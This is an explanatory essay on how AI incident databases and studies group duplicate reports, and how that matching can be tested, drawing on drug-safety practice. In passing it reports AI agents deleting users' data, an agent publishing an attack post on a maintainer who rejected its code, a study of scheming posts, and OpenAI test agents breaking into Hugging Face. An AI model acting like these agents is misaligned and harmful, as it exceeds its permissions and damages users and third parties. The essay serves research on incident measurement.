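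The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term, *z*<sub>wide</sub>, is a weighted sum of simple comparisons, much like the score in the 2025 version of vigiMatch. Seven comparisons check whether two labels agree, such as the type of harm or its severity. Ten measure the cosine similarity between short texts that a language model extracted from the reports, such as the main actor, the AI system, the cause and the result. The second term comes from a small neural network that takes the embeddings of the same ten texts as input. The network can learn combinations that a weighted sum can't express, for example that a shared company is stronger evidence when the AI system matches too.

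Neither term compares dates or places directly, even though the language model extracts both. This is surprising, since a shared date of onset is worth about 12 points in VigiBase. The classifier can tell the two Florida dog scams apart only if the extracted texts mention the dog, the owners or the city.

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two hand-curated collections that together contain over 2,000 incidents and 6,700 reports. For each pair of reports about the same incident, the training data included three pairs about different incidents. The researchers made these three pairs difficult by choosing reports that ranked high in the candidate search but belonged to another incident.

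### One cluster of 260,000 reports

In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues grouped the reports by the transitive rule, which puts two reports together if a chain of links connects them. This put more than 260,000 reports, or 98% of the collection, into a single cluster, far too many for one incident. Fewer than 4,800 reports were left over, so the whole dataset would have contained at most about 4,800 incidents.

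Random-graph theory, the mathematics of networks with randomly placed links, shows how few errors this takes. If each report has an average of *c* false links to other reports chosen at random, the share *S* of all reports that ends up in the largest cluster satisfies

$$S=1-e^{-cS}$$

When *c* is below 1, the only solution is zero, so all clusters stay small. At *c* = 2 the largest cluster contains 80% of the reports, and at *c* = 4 it contains 98%.

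RiskNet was probably well past that point. In the final test, the classifier wrongly linked about 3% of the candidate pairs that described different incidents. With up to 300 candidates per report, that would give each report about nine false links. To keep the average below one, the error rate would have to be under one in 300. The preliminary experiments may have used different settings, and real false links mostly connect similar stories rather than occurring at random. But correct links make the problem worse, because once five reports of one incident are together, a false link from any of them can connect the whole group to another.

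The researchers therefore switched to the complete-link rule, which adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there. This produced 54,386 groups averaging 4.9 reports each. About 30% of the groups contain a single report, and two thirds contain 2 to 20.

The largest group has 151 reports, which equals one report plus the 150 candidates that each of the two searches returns. This could be a coincidence, but if the two searches return mostly the same reports, as they might for a story that many outlets reprint, the search limit caps group size. Even if the two searches never overlapped, a story with 1,000 reports would have to split into at least four incidents. Zhang and colleagues chose the limit because incidents in the curated databases rarely have more than 40 to 50 reports, but that pattern may not hold for a collection this large.

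### 476 groups for 351 incidents

Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on 244,489 pairs from the two curated databases. Its precision was 51% and its recall 82%. Those rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Classifier links the pair | Classifier does not link the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same incident | 7,570 | 1,640 |
| Different incidents | 7,390 | 227,890 |

About half of the links are false. The 96.3% accuracy means very little, because a program that never linked anything would have scored 96.2%.

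The poor precision is partly deliberate. The program links any pair with an estimated match probability of at least 20%, because under the complete-link rule a single missing link can split an incident. With 82% recall and independent errors, the program would find all ten links within an incident of five reports only 14% of the time. A low threshold reduces this problem, and the program relies on the grouping rule to reject most of the false links. The rule works better for large groups, because a stray report can join a group of five only if it is falsely linked to all five, while one false link is enough to merge two single reports about different incidents.

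The groups did come out better than the pairs. To score them, the researchers compared each true incident *G* with a predicted group *P*:

$$\text{score}(G,P)=\frac{2\,|G\cap P|}{|G|+|P|}$$

The score for an incident and a group is twice the number of reports they share, divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect match scores 1. An algorithm pairs incidents with groups one to one to maximize the total score, and the final figure is the average over all true incidents. RiskNet scored 0.895.

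However, the program had divided 351 true incidents into 476 groups, 36% too many. The average covers only the true incidents, so at least 125 groups had no partner and no score of their own. They lowered the result only by taking reports away from other groups. The effect is small when the pieces are small, as one incident with ten reports shows:

| How the program divides the ten reports | Incidents counted | Score |
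|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 + 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 8 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 + 5 | 2 | 0.67 |

If every incident split as in the third row, the dataset would score almost the same as RiskNet while containing three times as many incidents as it should. False merges lower the score more. When two incidents of five reports each end up in one group, only one of them can be matched to it, with a score of 0.67, and the other scores zero. Anyone who tunes a program to this measure will therefore tend to prefer splitting incidents to merging them. The measure is reasonable for reading about individual incidents but a poor guide for counting them.

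If the full dataset had the same surplus of groups, its 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 incidents. I wouldn't rely much on that figure, because the full dataset differs from the test in several ways.

The full dataset has about 40 times as many reports as the two curated databases, so it contains many more similar stories about different events. About two thirds of its reports come from Chinese news, mostly from a commercial collection of negative stories about AI, and the researchers did not test the grouping on these. The embedding model handles many languages and reprinted articles are easy to match, which may help, but the results on Chinese news could be better or worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that "a small number" of groups may still be split, which understates the 36% surplus.

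### A language model as the judge

Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission to see whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. In half of 1,901 cases, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The resulting dataset, the Disclosure–Incident Securities Corpus, draws on the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. The same incident can appear in all three, so the researchers had to group the records before comparing them with the filings.

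The first step joined records that shared a database number or a link to the same article. A language model then removed OECD records that did not report actual harm from AI. Next, a program clustered records dated within 45 days of each other if their titles and summaries had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. The similarity was calculated from words, as in Event Registry, instead of embeddings. The threshold can be low because this step only finds candidates.

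A language model then received each cluster as a numbered list of titles, dates and summaries, and divided it into incidents. It was instructed to join records of the same occurrence, of one continuous episode involving the same system and company, or of a response to either. It had to keep apart similar but separate events, round-up articles, and cases of the same harm by different companies. When unsure, it also had to keep records apart, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

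The main advantage of a language model over a similarity score is that it can apply rules like these. The two Kosovo incidents in the AI Incident Database would get a very high similarity score, but a model can distinguish a campaign supporting a politician from one opposing him. Its decision still depends on the text it receives. If it receives only the two OECD summaries that leave out Adam Raine's name, it has little basis for joining them, so under the instruction to keep uncertain records apart, they would stay separate.

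The main grouping step may never merge two records from the two curated databases, whose editors have already decided what counts as one incident. Instead, the model uses a separate prompt to compare the most similar pairs one at a time and to check groups that the clustering step may have split in two. If the model answers "same", two more runs judge the pair without seeing the first answer, and the majority decides.

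This procedure mostly guards against false merges, since it rechecks only "same" answers. Suppose one run answers "same" for 90% of true duplicates and 10% of other pairs. A merge needs a "same" from the first run and from at least one of the next two. If the runs err independently, the rate of false merges falls from 10% to 0.10 × (1 − 0.90²), or 1.9%, while the share of duplicates found falls only from 90% to 0.90 × (1 − 0.10²), or 89.1%. But runs of one model on the same text are unlikely to err independently. If a summary lacks the detail that separates two victims, all three runs will lack it. The vote also doesn't cover the main grouping step, in which a single answer divides each cluster.

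The 45-day window is a poor fit for the team's own definition, which counts later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident, since lawsuits often come months after the harm. The databases also date their records differently. The AI Incident Database uses the date of the incident where it can, while the OECD uses the date of the news. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when a harm began and the date of its record, the median gap was 117 days. If the window relies on the databases' own dates, two records of the same harm can easily fall outside it, and could then be grouped only if they shared an article link or came up in the later check of pairs.

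After grouping, 9,001 incidents remained, 2,872 from the two curated databases and 6,129 found only in the OECD's monitor. Nobody appears to have measured how many of these are still duplicates or false merges. A human coder's labels for 100 incidents closely matched the model's, with a kappa of 0.92. Two models also checked matched filings, and each found that the filing described the right kind of harm in 89 of 94 cases. Both checks used incidents that had already been grouped, so neither could show that two incidents should have been merged. The team has released its data and prompts, so others could label a sample of pairs and measure both kinds of error.

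Surplus records would affect the study's main result only if they were more common for some kinds of incident than for others. If every disclosed incident had 1.36 records, as in RiskNet's test, and every undisclosed one had a single record, the true undisclosed share would be 58% instead of 50%, and the finding that companies leave out many of these risks would still hold.

### Product, action and sixty days

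*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for incidents that rarely make the news. Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers do not share. The researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. Language models narrowed these down to 895 posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence. The scores also cover related behaviour short of scheming, such as ignoring instructions.

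A single popular story can dominate such a collection. In one case, an AI agent deleted a user's emails, and 112 of the 895 posts were about it. The researchers removed duplicates in three stages:

| Stage | Rule for joining posts | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wording | Average word-overlap similarity of at least 0.45 | 809 |
| 2. Product and action | Same product and same type of action, at most 60 days in total, average similarity of at least 0.15 | 690 |
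| 3. Review | Inspection of groups with three or more posts | 698 |

The first stage compares a language model's short summaries of the posts. It uses average linkage, which joins two groups if their posts are similar enough on average. This is stricter than the transitive rule and looser than the complete-link rule.

The second stage finds posts that describe the same event in different words. A program searches for 20 product and company names, such as Claude and Replit, and for types of action, such as deleting data or lying. Two groups that share a product and an action can merge even if their wording differs greatly. But "Claude deleted data" describes a common kind of accident, so posts about separate events can easily match on both.

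The transitive rule again contributed to grouping errors. The 60-day limit applies to each merge, but a chain of merges can cover a longer period. One group joined six posts, dated from 27 December to 4 March, about six users who had lost an app directory, a database, bookmarks, user accounts, call recordings and a downloads folder. The review split this group into six incidents. The review also joined two groups that covered the same incident, in which an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

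The review itself seems to have wrongly split a group of five posts about Replit into five incidents. By the researchers' own descriptions, two of the posts concern the deletion of one production database and two concern the wiping of one codebase. The fifth is a round-up, so the group covers two incidents. The database deletion appears to be the one from July 2025, three months before the study period began.

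Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this stage a manual review, but they list Claude Opus 4.6, which had also scored the posts, as the software used for it. They report reviewing 14 viral incidents, although their appendix lists only 12 groups. They cited the Replit group's 93-day span as a sign of false links, yet left intact another group that spans 90 days. A long span is weak evidence either way, because people can keep posting about one event for months.

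False merges can't have lowered the final count of 698 by much. Most of the posts removed as duplicates belonged to the reviewed groups, so at most about 45 groups, of two posts each, went unchecked. Even if all of them were false merges, the total would rise by only 6%. The number of missed links is harder to bound, since two posts about the same event can go unlinked if they use different words and mention a product that isn't on the list.

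The main finding was that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Duplicates affect this growth figure more than they affect the total. If all 112 posts about the deleted emails fell in the last month, counting them as separate incidents would have made the increase 6.6-fold.

### Which error costs more

RiskNet's grouping rule and the securities corpus's instructions both treat a false merge as worse than a missed link. That makes sense for a catalogue, because a reader who finds two records of one event can still combine them, while an incident hidden inside another record is hard to recover. For a count, the two errors are equally bad, because a missed link raises the total by one and a false merge lowers it by one. A rule that always prefers separate records will produce totals that are too high, as RiskNet's test showed.

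The scheming study, by contrast, merges posts on fairly thin evidence, at least in its second stage. The study aimed to measure a rise in incidents, so the most damaging error would have been to count one viral story a hundred times. The review then separated some of the incidents that this stage had wrongly merged.

The studies also count different things. The scheming study counts the six people who lost data to Claude as six incidents. Editors of the AI Incident Database could record some of them as variants of one incident, and variants do not add to the database's total. Changing the similarity threshold cannot resolve that difference. Mengesha and colleagues also note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD define incidents slightly differently. The database's definition includes near harm, for example.

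The published figures allow a rough comparison of how much each choice matters:

| Choice | Published total | Total under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| RiskNet: complete-link instead of transitive grouping | 54,386 | At most about 4,800 |
| Securities corpus: including incidents found only by the OECD | 9,001 | 2,872 |
| Scheming study: grouping the posts at all | 698 | 895 |
| Scheming study: minimum score of 5 instead of 6 | 698 | 182 |

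A bad grouping rule can ruin a dataset, but the choice among sensible rules probably matters less than the choice of which incidents to include. Raising the minimum score by one point would remove nearly three quarters of the scheming incidents, whereas leaving every duplicate in place would increase the count by 28%. The scores are also uncertain. Two human experts who rated 52 posts had a weighted kappa of 0.70, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more, so many posts could plausibly fall on either side of the minimum score.

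*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents, had a similar share of duplicates. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 by comparing identifiers, shared sources, companies, dates and titles, which left 487 records. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between sources to estimate how many events every source missed, as they have done for war deaths. The compilers warn against using their duplicates this way, because the sources overlap and are not random samples.

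The scheming researchers' group still counts incidents through what it calls the Loss of Control Observatory. According to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. June's figure was therefore probably well below the 319 that the study counted in the 32 days to 12 March. Either reports fell in the spring and then recovered, or the method changed. Eastern Eye reports a total of more than 1,600 for 2026 and notes that most of the cases came from software developers who posted on X. However well the program groups reports, the count misses incidents that users never post about, such as an AI assistant quietly deleting an office worker's file.

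## How well the matching has been tested

Researchers in drug safety have measured both missed links and false merges. Tests on AI incidents have mostly asked whether a program can find the right incident for a report that has one, which leaves out several of the errors that matter. In this table, a dash marks something that nobody appears to have measured or published:

| System | Who labelled the test data | Sample | Precision | Recall | Subgroups | Test in daily use |
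|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vigiMatch, 2025 version | A doctor on the team; four national agencies | 100 flagged pairs; the agencies' known duplicates | 54% drugs, 92% vaccines | 40–86% drugs, 80–85% vaccines | Three countries | — |
| FDA algorithm | Reviewers who could see its suggestions | 26 case series from their own work | 67% | 71% | Size of the file | Six months |
| EudraVigilance | — | — | — | — | — | — |
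| AI Incident Database, 2022 tool | The database's editors | Existing reports, left out one at a time | — | 94% | Size of the incident, informally | — |
| AI Incident Database, models tested by Russo and colleagues | The database's editors | 475 held-out reports | — | 98% in the top three | Length of the text | — |
| OECD monitor, grouping | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| RiskNet | Editors of two databases | Likely matches among reports on 351 incidents | 51% of pairs | 82% of pairs | — | — |

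The percentages are not comparable between rows. For example, the FDA's 67% against vigiMatch's 54% does not show that the FDA's algorithm is better, because it searched case series, where duplicates are far more common than in VigiBase as a whole.

The most serious gap is the lack of precision figures for the AI Incident Database. Without them, it is unclear how often a program would wrongly file a new incident under an old one. RiskNet's results are not broken down by language. Only the FDA had the intended users try its tool, and it apparently didn't compare them with reviewers working without it.

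### Why precision and recall need separate samples

Duplicates are so rare that it is impractical to test a matching algorithm by labelling random pairs of reports by hand and comparing the labels with the algorithm's decisions. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by an expert group at the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), gives the example of a database with one million reports, 10% of which have a duplicate. A random pair then has a one-in-10-million chance of being a duplicate. Finding 100 duplicates would mean labelling about a billion pairs, which would take 1,900 years at one pair a minute.

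Precision takes much less work to measure because it concerns only the flagged pairs. Researchers can run the algorithm on random pairs and label the ones it flags, as Barrett and colleagues did for vigiMatch. With a sample of 100 flagged pairs, they can estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. The estimate applies only to one version of the algorithm at one threshold, so developers need to label new pairs if they change either.

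CIOMS also prefers that the people who label the data not know which model they are testing. In the vigiMatch test, a member of the research team judged only pairs that the algorithm had flagged, and presumably knew this. Mixing in similar pairs that the algorithm had rejected would have kept the reviewer from knowing which ones it had flagged.

Recall requires duplicates that someone found by other means, since a sample of flagged pairs contains none of the ones the algorithm missed. If an earlier algorithm found them, the result will probably be too high. Suppose a database contains 100 duplicate pairs, of which 60 are easy to recognise and 40 are hard. An old algorithm found 55 of the easy pairs and 5 of the hard ones, and these 60 become the reference set. A new algorithm finds 90% of easy pairs and 20% of hard ones:

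| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Recall of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 55 | 5 | 84% |
| Whole database | 60 | 40 | 62% |

The FDA's Silver set has this weakness because the agency's own algorithm found the duplicates in it. RiskNet's reference set has a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues took its incidents from two overlapping databases, used embeddings to find incidents that appeared in both, and then checked those matches by hand. Any shared incident that the embeddings missed would count as two separate incidents, and a program that correctly matched the two records would score lower for it.

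If two algorithms search the same random pairs, the one that finds more true duplicates has the higher recall, so comparing their recall requires neither a reference set nor the total number of duplicates. Barrett and colleagues ran both versions of vigiMatch on the same stream of pairs, and the 2025 version found 1.4 times as many drug duplicates per billion pairs as the older one. The counts were only 54 and 41, so the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.95 to 2.1, assuming the counts are independent.

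Adding extra duplicates to a test set makes it easier to build but inflates precision. Suppose an algorithm catches 80% of duplicates and wrongly flags 1% of other pairs. Its precision is 99% if half of the test pairs are duplicates, but only 23% if one pair in 270 is a duplicate, as in the FDA's labelled case series. CIOMS warns that recall can be overestimated too, because researchers' shortcuts for finding extra duplicates may favour the ones that are easy to detect.

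### False matches outside the sample

Labelling whole groups of records avoids the search for rare pairs, but it has its own problem. Binette, York and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, using 10,000 artificial records of people and a deliberately crude matching rule. The rule linked two records if, for example, they had the same first name, last name and year of birth. The researchers knew which person each record belonged to, so they could calculate the rule's true precision, which was 52%.

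They then tested the rule the way people often test with a benchmark. They picked 200 records at random, added every other record of the same people, and calculated precision within this small collection. Over 5,000 repetitions, precision was usually 100% and never below 80%.

The reason is that most false links from the sampled records led to people outside the sample, where the test ignored them. The sample held only about 2% of the records, so a false link had only about a 2% chance of landing inside it. The correction is to count the links that leave the sample. If every group has the same chance of selection,

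$$\text{precision}\approx\frac{C}{C+\tfrac12 O}$$

where *C* is the number of links inside the sampled groups, all of them correct, and *O* is the number of links from those groups to records outside them. The half is there because a false link has two ends, so a count of every group in the database would include it twice. If 100 sampled incidents contain 300 correct links and have 100 links to other incidents, precision is about 86%. Without the outside links it would seem to be 100%.

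A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. In a simulation where Binette and colleagues put 10% of the records into the wrong groups, the uncorrected estimate was about 20 points too high with either 100 or 400 sampled groups. The corrected estimate was typically off by about 4 points with 100 groups and less than 3 with 400. The bias barely affects recall, because the sample contains all the records of each sampled person.

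The work arose from a problem at PatentsView, a public database of US patents that uses an algorithm to identify which patents belong to the same inventor. Earlier tests had found nearly perfect precision and recall, but the staff were seeing more mistakes than those results implied. After training and a trial run on ten inventors, two staff members independently traced the patents of 100 others. The corrected estimates were 87% and 88% for precision, and 95% and 96% for recall. These may still be slightly too high, since the two staff members started from the algorithm's own groups and probably overlooked some errors.

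RiskNet's test probably has some of the same bias. It covered 351 incidents, or about 1,200 reports if they were typical of the reference set. The full dataset has more than 200 times as many reports, so it offers far more chances for a false link. The test included difficult non-matching pairs, which helps, but these could come only from the two reference databases.

### Pairs, reports and incidents

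Pair precision and recall can be a poor guide to the number of incidents, even when they are estimated accurately. An incident with ten reports contains 45 pairs. If a program splits it into two groups of five, only 20 of those pairs remain, so recall is 44%, but the database gains just one extra incident. If the program merges two incidents that have one report each, it creates only one wrong pair, and the number of incidents falls by one.

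Researchers have developed measures that count groups or reports instead, so that large incidents don't dominate the score. Cluster precision is the share of a program's groups that exactly match a true incident, and cluster recall is the share of true incidents that the program reproduces exactly. Both are strict, since one stray report makes a group of 24 count as wrong.

B-cubed, which Bagga and Baldwin introduced in 1998 for language processing, is more forgiving. It gives each report its own score and then takes the average. For a report *r*, let *P(r)* be the group the program puts it in and *G(r)* its true incident. With *N* reports in total,

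$$\text{precision}=\frac1N\sum_r\frac{|P(r)\cap G(r)|}{|P(r)|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac1N\sum_r\frac{|P(r)\cap G(r)|}{|G(r)|}$$

For a given report, precision is the share of reports in its group that describe the same incident, and recall is the share of all reports of that incident that are in the group. Both shares include the report itself.

Take a database of 20 reports, with one incident that has ten reports and ten incidents that have one each:

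| What the program does | Incidents counted | Pair precision | Pair recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Splits the large incident into two fives | 12 | 100% | 44% | 100% | 75% |
| Merges two of the single reports | 10 | 98% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Merges all ten single reports in twos | 6 | 90% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

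The last program gets much better pair scores than the one that split the large incident, even though it lost almost half of the incidents. Their B-cubed scores are about equally bad, because each program put ten reports in groups that are half wrong or half complete. B-cubed is fairer, but it still doesn't show that the incident count is off by one for the program that split the large incident and by five for the last program.

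Anyone who wants to count incidents should therefore estimate the count directly. Each report from an incident with four reports represents a quarter of an incident, so adding up 1/|*G(r)*| over all reports gives the exact number of incidents. A random sample of reports is enough to estimate it. If the sampled reports represent an average of 0.25 incidents each, a database of 8,000 reports contains about 2,000 incidents, however many records it lists. The estimate should come with B-cubed or a similar measure, because splits and merges can cancel out and make the total right even when the groups are wrong.

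### Guidance on testing and human review

CIOMS brought together people from regulators, drug companies and universities, including Niklas Norén, one of vigiMatch's developers. Its report has no legal force and covers only drug safety. But it treats duplicate detection as an extreme example of a wider problem, the search for rare events, so much of its advice would apply to any incident database.

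Developers should decide what performance is acceptable before they test, write down the labelling rules, and keep the test data away from the people building the model. They should also examine individual errors and results for subgroups. An organisation can use a looser threshold for flagging pairs if a person reviews every one, but should use a stricter one if software removes suspected duplicates before a statistical analysis.

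CIOMS distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A person can step in at every decision, monitor a system that mostly runs by itself, or decide whether to use the system at all. The editors of the AI Incident Database provide the first kind, since they confirm each match. Under the CIOMS guidance, an organisation that leaves people out of both the decisions and the monitoring should justify this with a risk assessment.

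Human review gets harder as the software improves, because people are more likely to miss rare errors than common ones. An editor who has approved 200 correct suggestions in a row may not read the next one carefully. One precaution would be to slip a few known false matches into the queue and see how many the editors catch.

If people and software work together, the test should measure their joint performance. CIOMS says drug safety has little experience with such studies. It also recommends checking whether a model gives the same answer when rerun on the same input, which matters for the language models that now judge whether two AI incident reports match. A model that gave a different answer on one pair in ten would produce different incident counts each time, even if its average accuracy stayed the same.

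After launch, organisations should keep checking a sample of the output, concentrating on whatever has changed. They can also rerun a set of examples with known answers after every update. Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom have described a more formal version, called a predetermined change control plan, for medical devices that use machine learning. The developer lists the planned changes, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. CIOMS tentatively suggests that the same approach could work in drug safety.

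### A test plan for an AI incident database

A database about the size of the AI Incident Database could measure most of what is missing with the following samples. The sizes are suggestions based on ordinary sampling error:

| Sample | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random reports, each traced to its full incident | 400 | B-cubed precision and recall; the true number of incidents |
| Every report from the three months after the model's training data end | Roughly 150 new incidents, plus later reports on known ones | Whether the program recognises new incidents |
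| Look-alike pairs | 100 | False merges of very similar events |
| Incoming reports, half with suggestions and half without | About 860 | Whether the tool helps editors |
| Decisions from the past month | 50 links and 50 new incidents | Whether performance is getting worse |

For the main sample, two people would independently find all the reports about the same incident as each sampled report. They would first remove reports that don't belong in the program's group, then search for missing ones by name, place, date and court case in every relevant language. They should not use the program's suggestions for this search, since they would then tend to miss the same reports as the program. At 20 minutes per report, the work would take the two of them about 270 hours in total.

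With 400 reports, B-cubed precision and recall would be accurate to within five points at worst. The estimated number of incidents would be accurate to within about 12% if incidents average four reports each and the values of 1/|*G(r)*| have a standard deviation of 0.3. That would be precise enough to detect a surplus as large as the 36% in RiskNet's test.

The sample should include at least 100 reports from each main language group, each broad region and each level of publicity, which could be one report, two to five, or more than five. Each sampled report counts towards all three quotas, so the plan doesn't need a separate sample for every combination. The results for each group would be accurate to within ten points at worst. For the overall figures, the analyst would weight the groups by their share of the database, which makes the intervals somewhat wider.

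Region matters because an algorithm can fail in particular countries, as the older vigiMatch did. Language and publicity matter because Event Registry had more trouble matching stories across languages when they received little coverage. Incidents with a single report also need extra attention because a random sample of reports over-represents famous incidents.

The two labellers need written rules before they start, such as whether to count a lawsuit as part of the original incident. They should be able to answer "same incident", "different incidents", "overlapping" or "cannot tell", because a round-up article or a regulator's summary may cover several incidents. Neither should see the match score. A third person would settle disagreements, and the database would publish how often the first two agreed.

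The test on later incidents would fill the gap left by Russo and colleagues. The developers would freeze the program, then feed it the next three months of reports in the order they arrived. None of the new incidents could have been in the training data, and the first report of each would have no correct match. With 150 new incidents, the developers could estimate the share that the program recognises as new to within about eight percentage points. The program would have to match each later report to the incident's description as it stood when the report arrived, before editors used that report to rewrite it.

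Results for look-alike pairs, such as the two Florida dog scams, should be reported separately. These pairs are useful for comparing models, but including them in the main sample would make ordinary performance look worse than it is.

A trial of the tool in daily use would show suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the incoming reports and hide them for the rest. Someone who doesn't know which half a report was in would later check the editors' decisions. Reliably detecting a drop in the error rate from 10% to 5% would take about 430 reports in each half. Collecting these reports would take around six months at the database's average pace since late 2024. The trial should also record how long each decision takes, since the FDA's reviewers disagreed about whether their tool saved time.

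All of these tests will uncover wrong merges, which editors need to be able to undo. The database should keep every original report and record who made each link and when, with which version of the program and at what score. Before each release, the staff could reverse 20 merges in a copy of the database and check that every report and tag returns to its old place.

Each public release should then come with its error rates, broken down by language, region and level of publicity, along with the threshold and model version. PatentsView's *Disambiguation evaluation* already reports test results for its matching. It uses nine hand-labelled datasets because no single one has all the properties a good test needs. Much of the necessary software also exists. ER-Evaluation's *Estimating Performance* documents a program that takes a sample of labelled groups and calculates pair, cluster and B-cubed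 scores with their margins of error. An incident database could use it to state, for example, that it lists 2,000 incidents but that the true number is probably between 1,500 and 1,900.

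## What carries over from drug safety to AI incidents

Most of the testing methods carry over to AI incidents unchanged, because they need only a sample of records and people to label them. Matching and counting are harder to transfer because they depend on what each record describes and which fields it contains, and AI incident records differ from drug reports in both.

### Units and fields

| | Drug case | AI incident |
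|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | One patient | A person, a group, a company or society at large |
| Product | One or more drugs, coded from a standard list | A system that sources may not name, or may name differently |
| Harm | Reactions, coded from a standard list | A description, perhaps with a broad category such as "reputational" |
| Time | A date of onset, if the reporter gives one | A day, a period or an episode with no clear end |
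| Usual source | Companies, health professionals and patients | Journalists |
| Ten people harmed by one product | Ten cases | One incident, one incident with nine variants, or ten incidents |

The last row causes the most trouble. Once someone has linked the duplicates in a drug database, the number of cases has a clear meaning, because each case has one patient. The number of AI incidents is harder to interpret, because a single incident can cover one person or thousands.

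Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two from 2024 and 12 from 2025. They estimated that the 2024 incidents covered two harms and the 2025 incidents between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 estimate is probably so high because one of the 12 incidents was based on an OpenAI statement about large numbers of users. The number of incidents rose sixfold while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold, and removing duplicates would not reconcile the two.

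A database can both overcount and undercount the same events. In November 2025, the OECD's monitor put seven lawsuits over ChatGPT into one record. Five days later, just outside its four-day window, it added a second record, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (OECD, 2025), apparently about the same seven suits. If each suit concerns one person, a drug database would have seven cases, so the monitor's two records overcount the news story by one and undercount the people by five.

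A match score can still work on AI incidents, but the records contain less evidence to add up. If one in eight records involved OpenAI, two records that both name the company would gain only three points. A shared victim's name or court case name would add far more, but many summaries omit these names.

The main lesson from vigiMatch's failure in two African countries is that an algorithm should calculate how common a detail is among comparable records. This also applies to AI incidents, where the comparable records for news are those from the same weeks. Suppose one in 1,000 records overall mentions an AI agent that escaped from a test, but one in 20 does so during a summer when several companies disclose such escapes. A match on that detail would score about 10 points using the overall rate, but about 4 using the rate for that summer.

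### One break-in under three rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The story developed over four months:

| Date | Development | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The break-in, by the AI Incident Database's date | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 10 |
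| 26 August | OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publish reports | 46 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

Accounts of the Hugging Face breach disagree on basic facts, as duplicate drug reports do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face at first did not know which model had powered the attack. Early accounts mentioned one or two agents, but METR then found that about 700 had attacked over six days (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). California's complaint also gives 700 agents, but says the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Exact matching on the attacker, the number of agents or the duration would therefore fail to link some of these reports,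 and the victim's name is the most reliable field to match on.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI wrote one report and enlisted METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to write an independent one about part of the incident. The two reports overlap, but they are separate evidence about one event, much like a patient's and a doctor's accounts of the same drug reaction.

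California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In an incident database, the suit belongs with the July break-in at Hugging Face as a later stage of the same incident, while similar break-ins by other companies' models are separate incidents.

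Three of the rules described earlier give different numbers of records for the break-in, METR's report and the lawsuit:

| Rule | Records | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: later reports and lawsuits belong to the original event | 1 | All three concern the same break-in |
| OECD monitor: an event collects articles for four days | Up to 3 | Both later developments fall far outside the window, although the duplicate search could rejoin them |
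| Securities corpus: compare records dated within 45 days of each other | 2 or 3 | The result depends on the date of the first record |

The result of the 45-day rule here depends on the starting date. By the AI Incident Database's date, METR's report came 46 days after the break-in, one day too late for a comparison. Counting from Hugging Face's disclosure, it came after 41 days and would be compared. The lawsuit came 82 days after METR's report, so even a chain of comparisons would not link it. Allmendinger and colleagues' definition of an incident includes later lawsuits and investigations, so all of these should count as one incident. A shared article link or their later check of pairs might still group them.

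### How the databases recorded it

The AI Incident Database has one record of the incident, *Incident 1604*, as its rule requires. In late November, the record had 12 reports, including both companies' own descriptions of what happened and an article about the agents also compromising a customer's account at a second company, Modal Labs. It did not include METR's report or the lawsuit. The database therefore counted the incident correctly, but its evidence was incomplete. For counting incidents, missing reports are a much less serious error than a duplicate incident, but they matter to anyone who uses the record to study what went wrong.

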